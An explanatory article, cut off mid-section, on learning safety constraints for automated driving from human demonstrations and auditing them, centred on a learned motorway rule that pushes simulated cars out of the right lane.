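# Unintended preferences in rules learned from human demonstrations, and how to audit a learned constraint

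## What a constraint learned from demonstrations is

A learned constraint is a rule about what a machine must not do that a program learns from recordings of behaviour. Such a rule can forbid more than anyone intended. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) obtained a rule from recordings of German motorway traffic. They interpret it as one that would push a simulated car out of the right lane. An audit is a way of finding such side effects before a machine acts on them.

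### States, actions, rewards and features

At each moment, a car on a motorway is in some *state*, which includes its speed, its place on the road and the vehicles around it. An *action*, such as braking lightly or steering left, brings it into the next state. The *agent*, here the car's software, chooses the actions, and its *policy* is how it chooses one in each state. The *reward* is the score the agent tries to maximise, such as one point for every hundred metres covered, and is separate from any constraint. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a person or another agent whose behaviour the designers want to learn from, such as one driver's trip along a filmed stretch of road.

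A rule also has to be written in terms of measured quantities, called its *features*. Baert and colleagues used ten for the motorway: the car's speed along and across the road, the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side, and the distances to the left and right road edges. A rule written in these features can require a bigger gap at higher speed, but not in rain, because none of them measures rain.

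### The constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, has a standard way of adding prohibitions. Each step now carries a cost as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\alpha$$

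- $\pi$ is the policy, and $\tau$ is one whole trip (a trajectory) that results from following it.
- $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at time step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps in the trip.
- $R$ is the reward for a step. $C$ is its cost, which is never negative.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor: the smaller it is, the less later steps count.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over all the trips the policy might produce.
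- $\alpha$ is the budget.

Suppose each step counts as 1 if the car is too close to the vehicle in front and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The condition on the right then limits the average number of too-close steps per trip to at most $\alpha$.

In an ordinary constrained problem the designers supply $C$, but in *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* they supply demonstrations instead. A program then infers $C$ from the demonstrations, usually by identifying rewarding behaviour that the demonstrators avoided.

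### Hard and soft constraints

A constraint with a budget of zero is *hard*, meaning the agent must never enter the forbidden situations. Costs cannot be negative, so an average cost of zero rules out even rare violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, state this requirement directly, as a condition that must hold with probability 1 at every time step.

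*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines a hard constraint as a set of forbidden combinations of state and action. Its example starts from a general model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit rules out every state above 100 km/h, and a particular engine cannot deliver more than 4 m/s². Both limits count as constraints, and a recording of the car looks the same whether a limit is set by law or by the machinery.

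With a budget above zero the constraint is *soft*: violations may happen, but not too often on average. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, illustrate the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". Three trips that use 2, 3 and 4 units satisfy the soft version, since the average is 3. The third trip breaks the hard version. Gaurav and colleagues argue for soft constraints wherever chance plays a part, because there an agent can rarely bring the probability of a violation down to zero. (Usage varies: some researchers say "soft" for any unwritten norm of comfort or courtesy, whatever its budget.)

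### Why learn a constraint at all

Some constraints can be written by hand instead of learned. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for its driving planner's top speed (13.9 m/s), largest acceleration (5 m/s²) and smallest gap to the vehicle in front (10 m). It uses a learned constraint for obstacles and the habits of human drivers, on the grounds that such norms are implicit, depend on context and are hard to specify. For example, drivers merging onto a motorway can tell whether a gap is large enough without being able to give a formula for it. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out, a gap that is acceptable in slow, dense traffic on a dry day is too small in fast, sparse traffic and bad weather.

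Regulators also rely on unwritten standards. In June 2026 the British government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the draft principles that will be used to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may use public roads. The vehicle must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to the government notice *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft describes such drivers under five themes, only one of which is obeying traffic rules. Others, such as anticipating hazards and interacting with other road users, are much harder to turn into a list of prohibitions.

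The second reason is that a constraint can be reused across jobs. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, considered it impractical to program every constraint into a robot for every job, and noted that many constraints do not depend on the job. For example, a car must keep clear of an accident scene wherever it is going. A copied policy is harder to reuse because it reflects what drivers did on the roads where they were recorded. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated Singapore traffic, which keeps to the other side of the road. The policy reached its goal in 42% of scenarios. Further training in a simulator built from the Singapore map raised that to over 90%.

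That result shows a copied policy transferring poorly, but not that a learned constraint would have transferred well. A constraint based on the distance to the right-hand road edge, for example, would have had a different meaning in the new setting.

Comparing constraints with penalties, which subtract points from the reward, gives better evidence for constraints. In an example from Liu and colleagues, with one unspecified number filled in here, the shortest route earns 10 points and the next shortest earns 9, yet experts always take the longer one. A learner can explain this by forbidding a place on the short route or by attaching a penalty of 1.5 points to it, which lowers that route's reward to 8.5. Both explanations reproduce what the experts did. But in a new setting where the longer route earns only 8, the agent with the penalty takes the short route, while the agent with the prohibition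 still takes the longer one. The prohibition is the better rule to carry over if the experts avoided the place because it was off limits, but the worse one if they merely disliked it.

Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, found the same contrast in a driving simulator. They expressed rules such as keeping a distance from other cars first as a penalty and then as a constraint, and changed the task. When the car had to pull over instead of holding its speed, the old penalty was so strong that the car did not pull over. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with the penalty tried to drive between them to keep its speed. Each scenario needed a penalty of a different size, whereas the constraint needed no adjustment. However, this comparison used the true constraint, and a faulty constraint is just as easy to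 carry over to a new task, along with its faults.

Baert and colleagues saw this happen with rules that were actually learned. They trained a simple simulated robot to reach a goal under rules learned from different robots and tasks. With rules from its own task, it earned a reward of 13.9. With rules from a car-like robot on the same task, it earned 12.2, but its cost under the true constraint rose from 27.9 to 41.0. With rules from the same simple robot pushing a box, the reward fell to 0.5 and the cost to 4.5, because those rules forbade so much that the robot made almost no progress toward the goal.

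### What can be wrong with a learned constraint

The *learned constraint* is the rule that the learner infers from demonstrations. It marks situations or actions as forbidden or costly. It is faulty where it disagrees with the *intended constraint*, which is the rule the designers wanted the learner to capture, whether or not anyone had written it down. A *false prohibition* is a situation that the learned constraint forbids but the intended constraint allows, and a *missed prohibition* is the reverse.

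In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated walkers crossing a small grid on which water was impassable. Some walkers preferred grass and others rock. From 20 recorded walks, the program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also produced false prohibitions by marking several ordinary tiles that no walker had happened to visit. The program had a threshold for how much evidence a prohibition needs. It missed forbidden tiles when the threshold was too high, and marked tiles the walkers merely disliked when it was too low. In a test over 50 sets of walks, about 87% of the tiles it marked were actually forbidden, and it found about 95% of all forbidden tiles.

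Constraints are harder to learn in larger problems. In four simple mazes, the method of Zhang and colleagues reached an average overlap of 0.71 between the learned forbidden area and the true one, against 0.43 for the best earlier method they tried. The score divides the area that both constraints forbid by the area that at least one of them forbids, so 1 would be a perfect match. The score is a useful summary but a poor guide to what an agent will do, because false and missed prohibitions both lower it. A constraint that makes a car avoid a safe lane could score the same as one that lets it drive into a wall.

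All these figures also depend on knowing the true constraint. The experimenters knew it because they had set it themselves, but for motorway driving it is unknown.

### How a prohibition becomes a preference

An *unintended preference* is a tendency that a learned constraint gives an agent without the designers intending it. "Preference" here describes only the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent wants anything.

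A choice between two lanes shows how a learned constraint can create an unintended preference. Suppose an agent earns 10 points per trip for staying in the right lane and 9 for moving to the left lane, because changing lanes takes a little time. The reward depends only on time, so without a constraint the agent stays on the right. Then suppose a learned constraint assigns a cost of 1 to each trip in the right lane. If the budget is zero, the agent moves left every time and gives up a point per trip. It would do the same if the right lane earned a thousand points. If the budget is 0.2, the agent can stay on the right in one trip out of five, and it earns 9.2 points on average.

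Liu and colleagues show that, with a single constraint, the constrained problem becomes one of maximising $r-\lambda c$, the reward minus the cost weighted by $\lambda$. The right lane is then worth $10-\lambda$ and the left lane 9. The two are equal when $\lambda=1$, and the left lane is worth more when $\lambda$ is higher. To an observer, the agent then behaves as if it were being rewarded for driving on the left.

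Gaurav and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or both. This makes constraints hard to learn, so their method, like many others, takes the reward as given and attributes any behaviour the reward doesn't explain to the constraint.

A false prohibition affects behaviour when it rules out something the agent would otherwise have done. The agent then takes the best remaining option. A rule that wrongly forbids driving at 300 km/h has no effect on a car that cannot go faster than 200, but in the two-lane case, forbidding one lane amounts to requiring the other. Missed prohibitions can also create unintended preferences. If a rule correctly forbids tailgating in the left lane but fails to forbid it in the right, an agent in a hurry has a reason to choose the right lane that the designers did not intend.

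### The steps of an audit

An audit compares the learned constraint with the intended one, and then looks at what agents do under it. Since the intended constraint may exist only in people's heads, the auditors first need a *reference standard*, a written statement of the intended behaviour. The work then runs in this order:

1. State the intended behaviour in a reference standard.
2. Read the learned rule and compare it with the standard.
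3. Test how agents behave under the rule.
4. Trace any suspect part of the rule to the demonstrations behind it.
5. Repair the rule and check it again.

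## The highway rule that pushed cars out of the right lane

Baert and colleagues printed their motorway rule in full, so readers can check each clause. They checked part of it themselves in an appendix, calling the last clause "debatable" because a car that obeyed it would prefer the left or middle lane. German law generally requires drivers to keep right. They inferred the lane preference from the formula and did not report which lanes their simulated cars used.

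### The recordings

The demonstrations came from highD, a collection of vehicle tracks from German motorways. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, filmed traffic with a camera drone flown beside the road at six sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. They made 60 recordings totalling 16.5 hours and used software to extract the movements of about 110,000 vehicles. Drivers could hardly see the drone, so they had no reason to drive differently.

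The camera covered only about 420 m of road, though, and the median vehicle stayed in the picture for 13.6 seconds. The team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. About 23% of the vehicles were trucks, and average speeds clustered around 80 km/h for trucks and 120 km/h for cars. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) searched the same recordings for test scenarios and found mainly fast traffic, with no case of a vehicle ahead braking to a standstill.

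Krajewski and colleagues wanted realistic traffic for testing automated vehicles, so they kept whatever drivers did, including tailgating and risky lane changes. Baert and colleagues used these tracks as expert demonstrations.

To train simulated cars on this traffic, Baert and colleagues used *CommonRoad-RL*, a toolbox that Wang, Krasowski and Althoff (2021) built for such training. It divides highD into 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds. In each, the simulated car replaces a randomly chosen recorded vehicle, starts where that vehicle started, and has that vehicle's final state as its goal. Baert and colleagues trained cars on all 3,000 scenarios and, separately, on a set of 52.

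The formula uses these symbols for the ten features:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $v_x$, $v_y$ | Speed along and across the road, in m/s |
| $p_0$, $p_1$, $p_2$ | Distance in metres to the nearest vehicle behind, in the left, own and right lane |
| $p_3$, $p_4$, $p_5$ | Distance in metres to the nearest vehicle ahead, in the left, own and right lane |
| $d_{\text{left}}$, $d_{\text{right}}$ | Distance in metres to the left and right road edge |

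The numbering of the six neighbours is partly an inference. In their comments on the rule, Baert and colleagues identify $p_0$ as the vehicle behind on the left, $p_3$ as the one ahead on the left and $p_4$ as the one ahead in the same lane. They also use $p_4$ for the vehicle behind in the same lane, presumably a slip for $p_1$. Following this pattern, $p_2$ is the vehicle behind on the right and $p_5$ the one ahead on the right. However, they list the features of the vehicles ahead before those of the vehicles behind, which would suggest the opposite numbering.

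Baert and colleagues also do not state how they measured these distances. In *Questions regarding the observation space*, a CommonRoad-RL developer explained that the toolbox has two methods. One takes the distance along the road between the centres of the vehicles, and the other takes the shortest distance between their outlines. For two cars 4.5 m long, a distance of 18.83 m between centres leaves 14.33 m between bumpers.

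### How the tree drew its boxes

An ordinary decision tree learns to tell apart two or more kinds of example, such as safe and unsafe driving. Recordings of human drivers provide only one kind, namely what the drivers did. Itani, Lecron and Fortemps designed a tree for this situation in *A One-Class Classification Decision Tree Based on Kernel Density Estimation* (2018). It encloses the examples in boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as an outlier. Applied to driving, it works like this:

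1. Turn every moment of every recorded trip into a point with ten coordinates, one for each feature, and draw one large box around all the points.
2. For each feature, estimate how densely its values are packed. The method, *kernel density estimation*, places a small smooth bump on every recorded value and adds the bumps up.
3. Find the peaks of the resulting curve, called its *modes*, and give each peak an interval of its own.
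4. Score how cleanly each feature divides the points in this way, and split the box along the best one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 inside each new box until the tree reaches its maximum depth.

Suppose most recorded cars drove about 2 m or about 5.5 m from the right road edge, and few drove in between. The curve for this feature then has two peaks, and the tree creates two intervals, roughly one per lane. The motorway rule contains such a boundary at 4.65 m.

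Baert and colleagues then forbid everything outside the boxes. An outlier is only a point unlike the others, so this step turns "drivers rarely did this" into "the car must not do this". They see this as an advantage because a few bad demonstrations will not spoil the rule if they fall outside the boxes. But good driving that is rare also falls outside. They also warn that a deeper tree produces a more restrictive rule, which may forbid acceptable situations that are absent from the demonstrations.

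The next step is to translate the tree into a formula. The formula is a list of *clauses*. A clause is true when all of its conditions hold, and the car breaks the rule when any clause is true. (Logicians call this disjunctive normal form.) Baert and colleagues illustrate it with a small square map on which experts travel from the bottom left corner to the top right. The experts go along the bottom and then up the right-hand side, to avoid a forbidden area. With $x$ for the horizontal position and $y$ for the vertical one, the tree encloses their paths in two boxes:

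$$0.1\le x\le 0.7,\ \ 0.1\le y\le 0.3\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\le x\le 0.9,\ \ 0.1\le y\le 0.9$$

The formula for this map has six clauses, which together cover everything outside the two boxes. One forbids $y$ above 0.3 while $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.7. Baert and colleagues also add two limits for every feature, forbidding values below the lowest or above the highest in the demonstrations.

The paper's general equation for the translation is wrong as written, because it forbids nearly everything when a feature has two intervals: a value inside one interval lies outside the other. The worked example doesn't have this problem, so the program probably didn't either, but anyone who rebuilds the method should follow the example instead of the equation.

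A more important error in the theory is the claim by Baert and colleagues that a union of boxes is convex. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A single box is convex, but a union of boxes may not be. In their own map, the points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are both allowed, but (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them, is forbidden. If the tree could represent only convex sets, it could not represent a route that bends around an obstacle.

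They wanted convexity because of a 2023 result by Lindner, Chen and others, which shows that the average feature values of all policies that obey the true constraints form a convex set. A policy whose averages lie between those of safe demonstrations is therefore safe too. This guarantee does not carry over to the tree, because the tree's boxes do not form a convex set and they contain single moments of driving instead of averages over whole trips. Even a valid guarantee of this kind would not have helped with the right lane, because it would have shown that whatever the rule allows is safe, without showing whether what it forbids is dangerous.

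### Training and pruning

At each time step, the car receives a cost of 1 if any clause of the formula is true, and 0 otherwise. A time step at the edge of the road therefore adds the same cost as a time step of uneventful driving in the wrong lane. The highD recordings have 25 time steps per second. If the simulation keeps that rate, ten seconds in a forbidden lane add a cost of 250, while one time step dangerously close to another car adds 1.

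Baert and colleagues trained the car with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves a policy in small steps. The Lagrangian part raises the cost's weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is over the budget and lowers it while the cost is under. They do not give the budget for the motorway, so we can't tell how much reward a car would have given up to avoid a clause.

During training, the program counts how often it checks each clause and how often the clause turns out to be true. It checks clauses with fewer conditions first. Afterwards it deletes every clause for which

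$$\frac{\text{number of times true}}{\text{number of times checked}}$$

is below a threshold. On the small map, pruning removes five of the six clauses and keeps the one that blocks the direct route to the goal. For the motorway the threshold was 0.001, so every clause in the printed rule was true at least once per thousand checks.

Baert and colleagues justify this with the usual argument of inverse constrained reinforcement learning. If a car in training often breaks a clause, the forbidden behaviour is probably rewarding, so the experts' avoidance of it suggests a real constraint. A clause that the car never breaks probably describes a part of the feature space that offers no extra reward.

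This is a reasonable way to remove clauses that make no difference, but it tests only whether a clause gets in the way of reward, and an unwanted clause can do that as well as a wanted one. Suppose the program checks two clauses 100,000 times each. A ban on using the right lane when the road is clear applies 20,000 times, because the car tends to drive there, so its ratio is 0.2 and the program keeps it. A ban on reversing applies 50 times, so its ratio is 0.0005 and the program deletes it, although everyone would want to keep it. The argument also leaves out the possibility that the experts had some other reason for their behaviour, or that the recordings may not show it.

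### The last clause

The clause that Baert and colleagues found debatable forbids every situation in which all of these conditions hold:

$$\begin{aligned}
&-0.95\le v_y\le 0.96\\
&\wedge\ 2.02\le d_{\text{right}}<4.65\\
&\wedge\ 325.83\le p_0\le 500\\
&\wedge\ 219.6\le p_1\le 500\\
&\wedge\ p_3>344.91
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". In words, the car breaks the rule if it

- is not moving sideways at more than about 1 m/s,
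- is in the right lane, judging by its distance from the right road edge,
- has no vehicle within 325.83 m behind it in the left lane,
- has no vehicle within 219.6 m behind it in its own lane, and
- has no vehicle within 344.91 m ahead of it in the left lane.

In their own description of the clause, Baert and colleagues mention only the two distances in the left lane and leave out the vehicle behind the car in its own lane. They indicate the restriction to the right lane only indirectly, in a remark about the preceding clauses. Someone who read the description without the formula might think the clause applies in every lane.

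If $p_0$ to $p_2$ are the vehicles ahead and $p_3$ to $p_5$ the vehicles behind, the clause applies when the left lane is clear in both directions and the car's own lane is clear ahead. Even with this numbering, the car would still break the rule by driving in the right lane next to an empty left one.

A car in this situation can make the clause false in several ways, but most depend on other drivers. It could wait for someone to come up behind it, or try to catch up with a distant vehicle in the left lane. Changing lanes is the only method the car controls completely. This raises its distance from the right edge above 4.65 m, so the clause no longer applies.

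On an empty motorway at night, the rule's conditions about traffic always hold, so a car cruising in the right lane would incur a cost at every step. Few ways of driving are more harmless, so this is a false prohibition by almost any standard.

### The other clauses

Baert and colleagues questioned only the last clause, but several others have problems too. These are the short ones:

| Forbidden | In plain terms | Problem |
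|---|---|---|
| $v_x<20.67$ | Driving slower than 74 km/h | Outlaws slowing down for a traffic jam |
| $v_x>47.47$ | Driving faster than 171 km/h | None obvious |
| $v_y<-0.95$ or $v_y>0.96$ | Moving sideways faster than about 1 m/s | Outlaws a quick swerve around an obstacle |
| $p_4<18.83$ | Being within 19 m of the vehicle ahead | Too weak: at 120 km/h, 19 m is about 0.6 seconds |
| $p_1<18.83$ | Being within 19 m of the vehicle behind | Makes the car pay for another driver's tailgating |
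| $d_{\text{right}}<2.02$ | Being within 2 m of the right road edge | May outlaw the middle of the right lane |
| $d_{\text{left}}<4.42$ | Being within 4.4 m of the left road edge | May outlaw the whole left lane |

The minimum speed is the most dangerous of these. A car approaching a standing queue has to slow to well below 74 km/h, and the rule penalizes it for every moment below that speed. If it doesn't slow down, it is penalized for getting too close to the vehicle ahead. The rule has no exception for cases where braking is the only safe option, and the recordings contain little slow traffic from which the tree could have learned one.

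The limit on the vehicle behind could produce another unintended preference. A car cannot stop another vehicle from tailgating it, but it can speed up or change lanes, and either would reduce its penalty.

The rule uses the same distance, 18.83 m, for the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind. This makes sense if 18.83 m is the shortest distance in the demonstrations, because the distance ahead of one recorded car is also the distance behind another. But among 110,000 vehicles, including known tailgaters, the shortest distance ought to be smaller. The program may have learned from only a small part of highD, or the tree may have cut off the rarest values. Baert and colleagues do not state how many tracks they used as demonstrations, or whether the printed rule belongs to the set of 52 scenarios or the set of 3,000.

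The limits at the road edges are hard to reconcile with the lane widths. *V2V Spatiotemporal Interactive Pattern Recognition and Risk Analysis in Lane Changes* (Zhang, Zou and Wu, 2021) lists the widths of 26 lanes at five of the six sites, which range from 3.53 to 4.24 m. A car in the middle of the leftmost lane is therefore about 2 m from the edge of that lane. If the road edge is the edge of the lane, a minimum of 4.42 m rules out the whole left lane. On a road with two lanes in each direction, the rule would then always forbid the left lane, and would also forbid the right lane whenever the road is clear. Baert and colleagues expect the car to prefer "the left or middle lane", so they cannot have read the clause this way.

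The limit on the right has a similar problem. A car centered in a right lane narrower than 4.04 m is less than 2.02 m from the edge, so it would break the rule regardless of traffic. Twenty of the 26 lanes are narrower than that.

The definitions don't resolve this, because Wang and colleagues define these CommonRoad-RL features as the sideways distance to the road edge without specifying which part of the car they measure from. A developer told Cheng, in *Map for training*, that the road map comes from the information supplied with highD. CommonRoad's conversion program can add a hard shoulder to that map, though it doesn't by default. A hard shoulder would move the right road edge outwards, so the boundaries at 2.02 and 4.65 m would no longer correspond to the right lane.

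Most of the longer clauses apply either in the right lane or in the second lane from the right. Some of those for the right lane demand a distance of 29.48 m to the vehicle ahead if nobody is close behind in the left lane. This could reflect a sensible habit, since a driver who is free to overtake has no need to follow closely. (Another clause mentions 26.81 m, but its conditions appear to contradict each other.)

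The clauses for the second lane are stranger, because on a three-lane road a car in the middle lane would break the rule every time somebody overtook it. These clauses apply between 4.65 and 7.38 m from the right edge, which includes the middle of the second lane at all five sites. If another vehicle is following in the same lane within 328.76 m, the car breaks the rule whenever a vehicle in the next lane to the left is within about 236 m, ahead or behind. Without such a follower, the distances are shorter, at 155.9 m behind and 136.43 m ahead. The clauses have no effect on two-lane roads, which have no lane further to the left. They may have been learned because most of the demonstrations in this band came from two-lane roads, where drivers in the second lane never have anyone to their left.

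### Why the published results could not show a lane preference

Baert and colleagues did not have the true constraints for the motorway, so they could not count violations. Instead, they reported the reward, the percentage of trips with a collision and the percentage in which the car left the road. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, cars that followed the learned rule did better on all three measures than cars trained without constraints. They also did better than cars trained with hand-written penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

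These results are good evidence that the rule prevented some serious errors. But they cover only collisions and leaving the road, not which lane a car uses. A car that stays in the left lane can get the same perfect score on both measures as one that stays in the right lane.

The reward is almost as uninformative. In CommonRoad-RL's basic version, a car gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for a collision, 20 for leaving the road and 10 for running out of time. A more detailed version adds points for getting closer to the goal, keeping a safe distance and staying in the centre of whichever lane the car is in. A lane preference could lower the reward if the goal was in the right lane and the car failed to get back there in time, but this would look like any other missed goal. A car that moved left and returned before the end would lose little or nothing.

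The simulation also doesn't show how a car in the wrong lane affects other drivers. On a real motorway, a slow car in the left lane makes others brake or overtake on the wrong side. The surrounding vehicles in the simulation repeat recorded movements and don't react to the car, so the problem shows up only if one of them hits it. In 2021, Wang and colleagues still listed traffic that responds to the car as a future addition.

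### A possible cause: the edge of the picture

Drivers have their own reasons to avoid the right lane, such as slow trucks. But the last clause applies only when the traffic is clear, which is oddly specific. The following explanation fits the numbers, but it is a hypothesis that Baert and colleagues did not test.

The explanation depends on what CommonRoad-RL records when a neighbouring vehicle is missing. A developer explains in *Default observation values for non present features* that it assumes an imaginary vehicle at the limit of the sensor's range, because a distance of zero would mean a collision. Baert and colleagues give a range of 0 to 500 m, so a missing vehicle probably appears in their data as one 500 m away.

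The camera covered only about 420 m of road. The last clause requires the nearest vehicles in the left lane to be at least 325.83 m behind and more than 344.91 m ahead. These distances add up to about 671 m, so at least one of the two vehicles must be imaginary.

When a car has just entered the picture, the camera shows no road behind it, so the data contain no vehicles there, even if three are following closely. Almost 420 m of road is visible ahead of it, usually with a vehicle somewhere in the left lane. The figures in Krajewski and colleagues imply that about 27 vehicles were in view at any time, spread over four to six lanes. The combination "nobody behind and nobody ahead on the left" would therefore be rare in the recordings, and the tree would leave it outside its boxes. If so, the clause reflects the camera's position more than drivers' habits.

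The recordings could be used to test this hypothesis. If it is right, most of the right-lane moments with no vehicle behind should come from the first part of the picture. If those moments are spread evenly along the road, something else is the cause.

Whatever the cause, the way missing vehicles are coded makes the rule fragile. Users can change the sensor's range, and a configuration posted in *Training RL Agent with no obstacle* sets it to 100 m. A missing vehicle would then appear to be 100 m away, so the last clause, which requires distances of more than 300 m, could never be true. The clauses for the second lane would always be true, even on an empty road, because every neighbour would seem to be closer than 236 m. The formula would then push cars out of the second lane instead of the right lane.

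## How missing behaviour becomes a prohibition

Most constraint learners rely on the inference that if demonstrators passed up a chance to earn more reward, a rule must have stopped them. Chou and colleagues set this out for demonstrators who always take the permitted route with the highest reward. Any higher-reward route that the vehicle could physically have driven must then break an unknown rule somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

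*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) illustrates this with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal. The lower one offers the shorter route, but a lion is sitting on it. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. The expert takes the longer route, so the learner concludes, correctly in this case, that the lower bridge is off limits. But if the expert had only wanted the view from the upper bridge, the recordings would have looked the same and the learner would have inferred the same prohibition.

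The inference therefore holds only if the reward covers everything the demonstrators cared about, and if they knew about the better option and were good at choosing. The one-class tree that produced the motorway rule uses this inference only for pruning, but other learners derive the whole constraint from it.

### Choosing the prohibition that best explains the data

Scobee and Sastry turned the inference into a statistical calculation. Their program needs the demonstrations, the reward, a list of candidate prohibitions and a model of how each action changes the state. It treats the demonstrators as people who usually, but not always, choose well. The probability of a trip grows exponentially with its reward:

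$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if }\tau\text{ obeys }C,\ \text{and }0\text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\text{ obeys }C}e^{R(\tau)}$$

- $\tau$ is a trip and $R(\tau)$ its total reward.
- $C$ is a set of prohibitions.
- $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all permitted trips, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

A trip worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Forbidding a trip that nobody took removes a term from the sum $Z(C)$, which makes all the remaining trips more probable, including the recorded ones. But if a constraint forbids any recorded trip, the recordings become impossible. The best constraint therefore rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out any demonstration.

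If the program may choose any set of prohibitions, the result is always the same: it forbids every combination of state and action that is missing from the recordings. Scobee and Sastry point this out themselves. To avoid it, their program adds one small prohibition at a time:

1. Calculate what share of trips would enter each state, take each action or show each feature under the constraint so far.
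2. Discard every candidate prohibition that any demonstration breaks.
3. Pick the remaining candidate that would rule out the largest share of trips.
4. Measure how much closer this prohibition brings the expected trips to the recorded ones. If the gain is above a threshold, add the prohibition and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The gain in step 4 is a drop in the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. If the model predicted that a share $p$ of trips would break the new prohibition, and no demonstration does, the gain is $-\ln(1-p)$. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1, which corresponds to a share of about 9.5%. So the program can forbid a place if the model predicted that roughly one trip in ten would go there and no recorded trip does.

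The output is a list of forbidden states, actions and features. Adding prohibitions one by one may not produce the best list, but Scobee and Sastry prove that it rules out at least 63% as much expected behaviour as the best list of the same length. This guarantee covers only how much behaviour the list rules out, and much of that behaviour may have been acceptable.

In a simulated grid, the program produced more false prohibitions with a lower threshold or fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the expected trips closely matched the recorded ones even though many of the prohibitions were false. A close fit to the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a constraint is right.

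Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor, which they divided into one-foot squares. They had learned the reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, so it probably reflected how people really walk. The program found the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it.

The program can also miss prohibitions. In the simulated grid, one diagonal move was forbidden, but it led away from the goal, so hardly any trip would have used it even if it were allowed. Its absence from the recordings was therefore expected, and the program never added it to the list.

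### Ten drivers and two lanes

Whether missing behaviour becomes a prohibition depends heavily on the reward. Suppose a road has two lanes, every trip stays in one of them, and both lanes earn the same reward. All ten recorded drivers choose the left lane. Without a constraint, the model gives each driver a probability of 1/2 of choosing the left lane, so the likelihood of ten such trips is $(1/2)^{10}=1/1024$. Forbidding the right lane raises the likelihood to 1. The log-likelihood therefore rises by $\ln 2\approx0.693$ per driver, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 2.

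Now suppose the drivers avoided the right lane because slow trucks made it worth 3 units less. If the reward includes this difference, the model already predicts that about 95% of drivers will choose the left lane. Forbidding the right lane then gains only $\ln(1+e^{-3})=0.049$, which is below even a threshold of 0.05. The table adds a third case, in which the reward wrongly favours the right lane.

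| Reward of the right lane compared with the left | Expected share of trips in the right lane | Likelihood of ten left-lane trips | Gain from forbidding the right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 more | 95.3% | 1 in 17 trillion | 3.049 |
| Equal | 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 0.693 |
| 3 less | 4.7% | 0.615 | 0.049 |

Only the reward changes between rows; the ten recordings stay the same. Whether the program forbids the lane therefore depends on the reward. If drivers avoid something for a reason the reward leaves out, the program adds a constraint against it. For example, CommonRoad-RL's basic reward has no term for the discomfort of driving behind a truck.

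An error in the other direction hides real prohibitions. Suppose the right lane is actually closed, but the reward function wrongly scores it 3 units lower than the left lane. The gain is again 0.049, so the program misses the closure.

The gain does not depend on the number of drivers. Scobee and Sastry chose a measure with this property because the likelihood itself shrinks as demonstrations are added. But it also means that one driver in the left lane produces the same gain as ten, 0.693, so the threshold cannot separate the two cases. A single driver with no preference would choose that lane half the time, whereas ten such drivers would all choose it only once in 1,024 times.

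If even one driver uses the right lane, the program discards the prohibition on it, however many others stay on the left, because the prohibition would make that driver's trip impossible. Here the discarded prohibition is false, but one speeding driver could make the program discard a real speed limit in the same way. A density-based learner, such as the one-class tree, may still forbid the lane because few drivers use it, and a soft-constraint learner may still limit its use.

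### Training a network to recognise avoidance

Scobee and Sastry's program has to list every state and action, which is impossible when speeds and positions vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network. For each state and action the network gives a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed and 0 forbidden. The method needs demonstrations, the reward and a simulator, and it repeats these steps:

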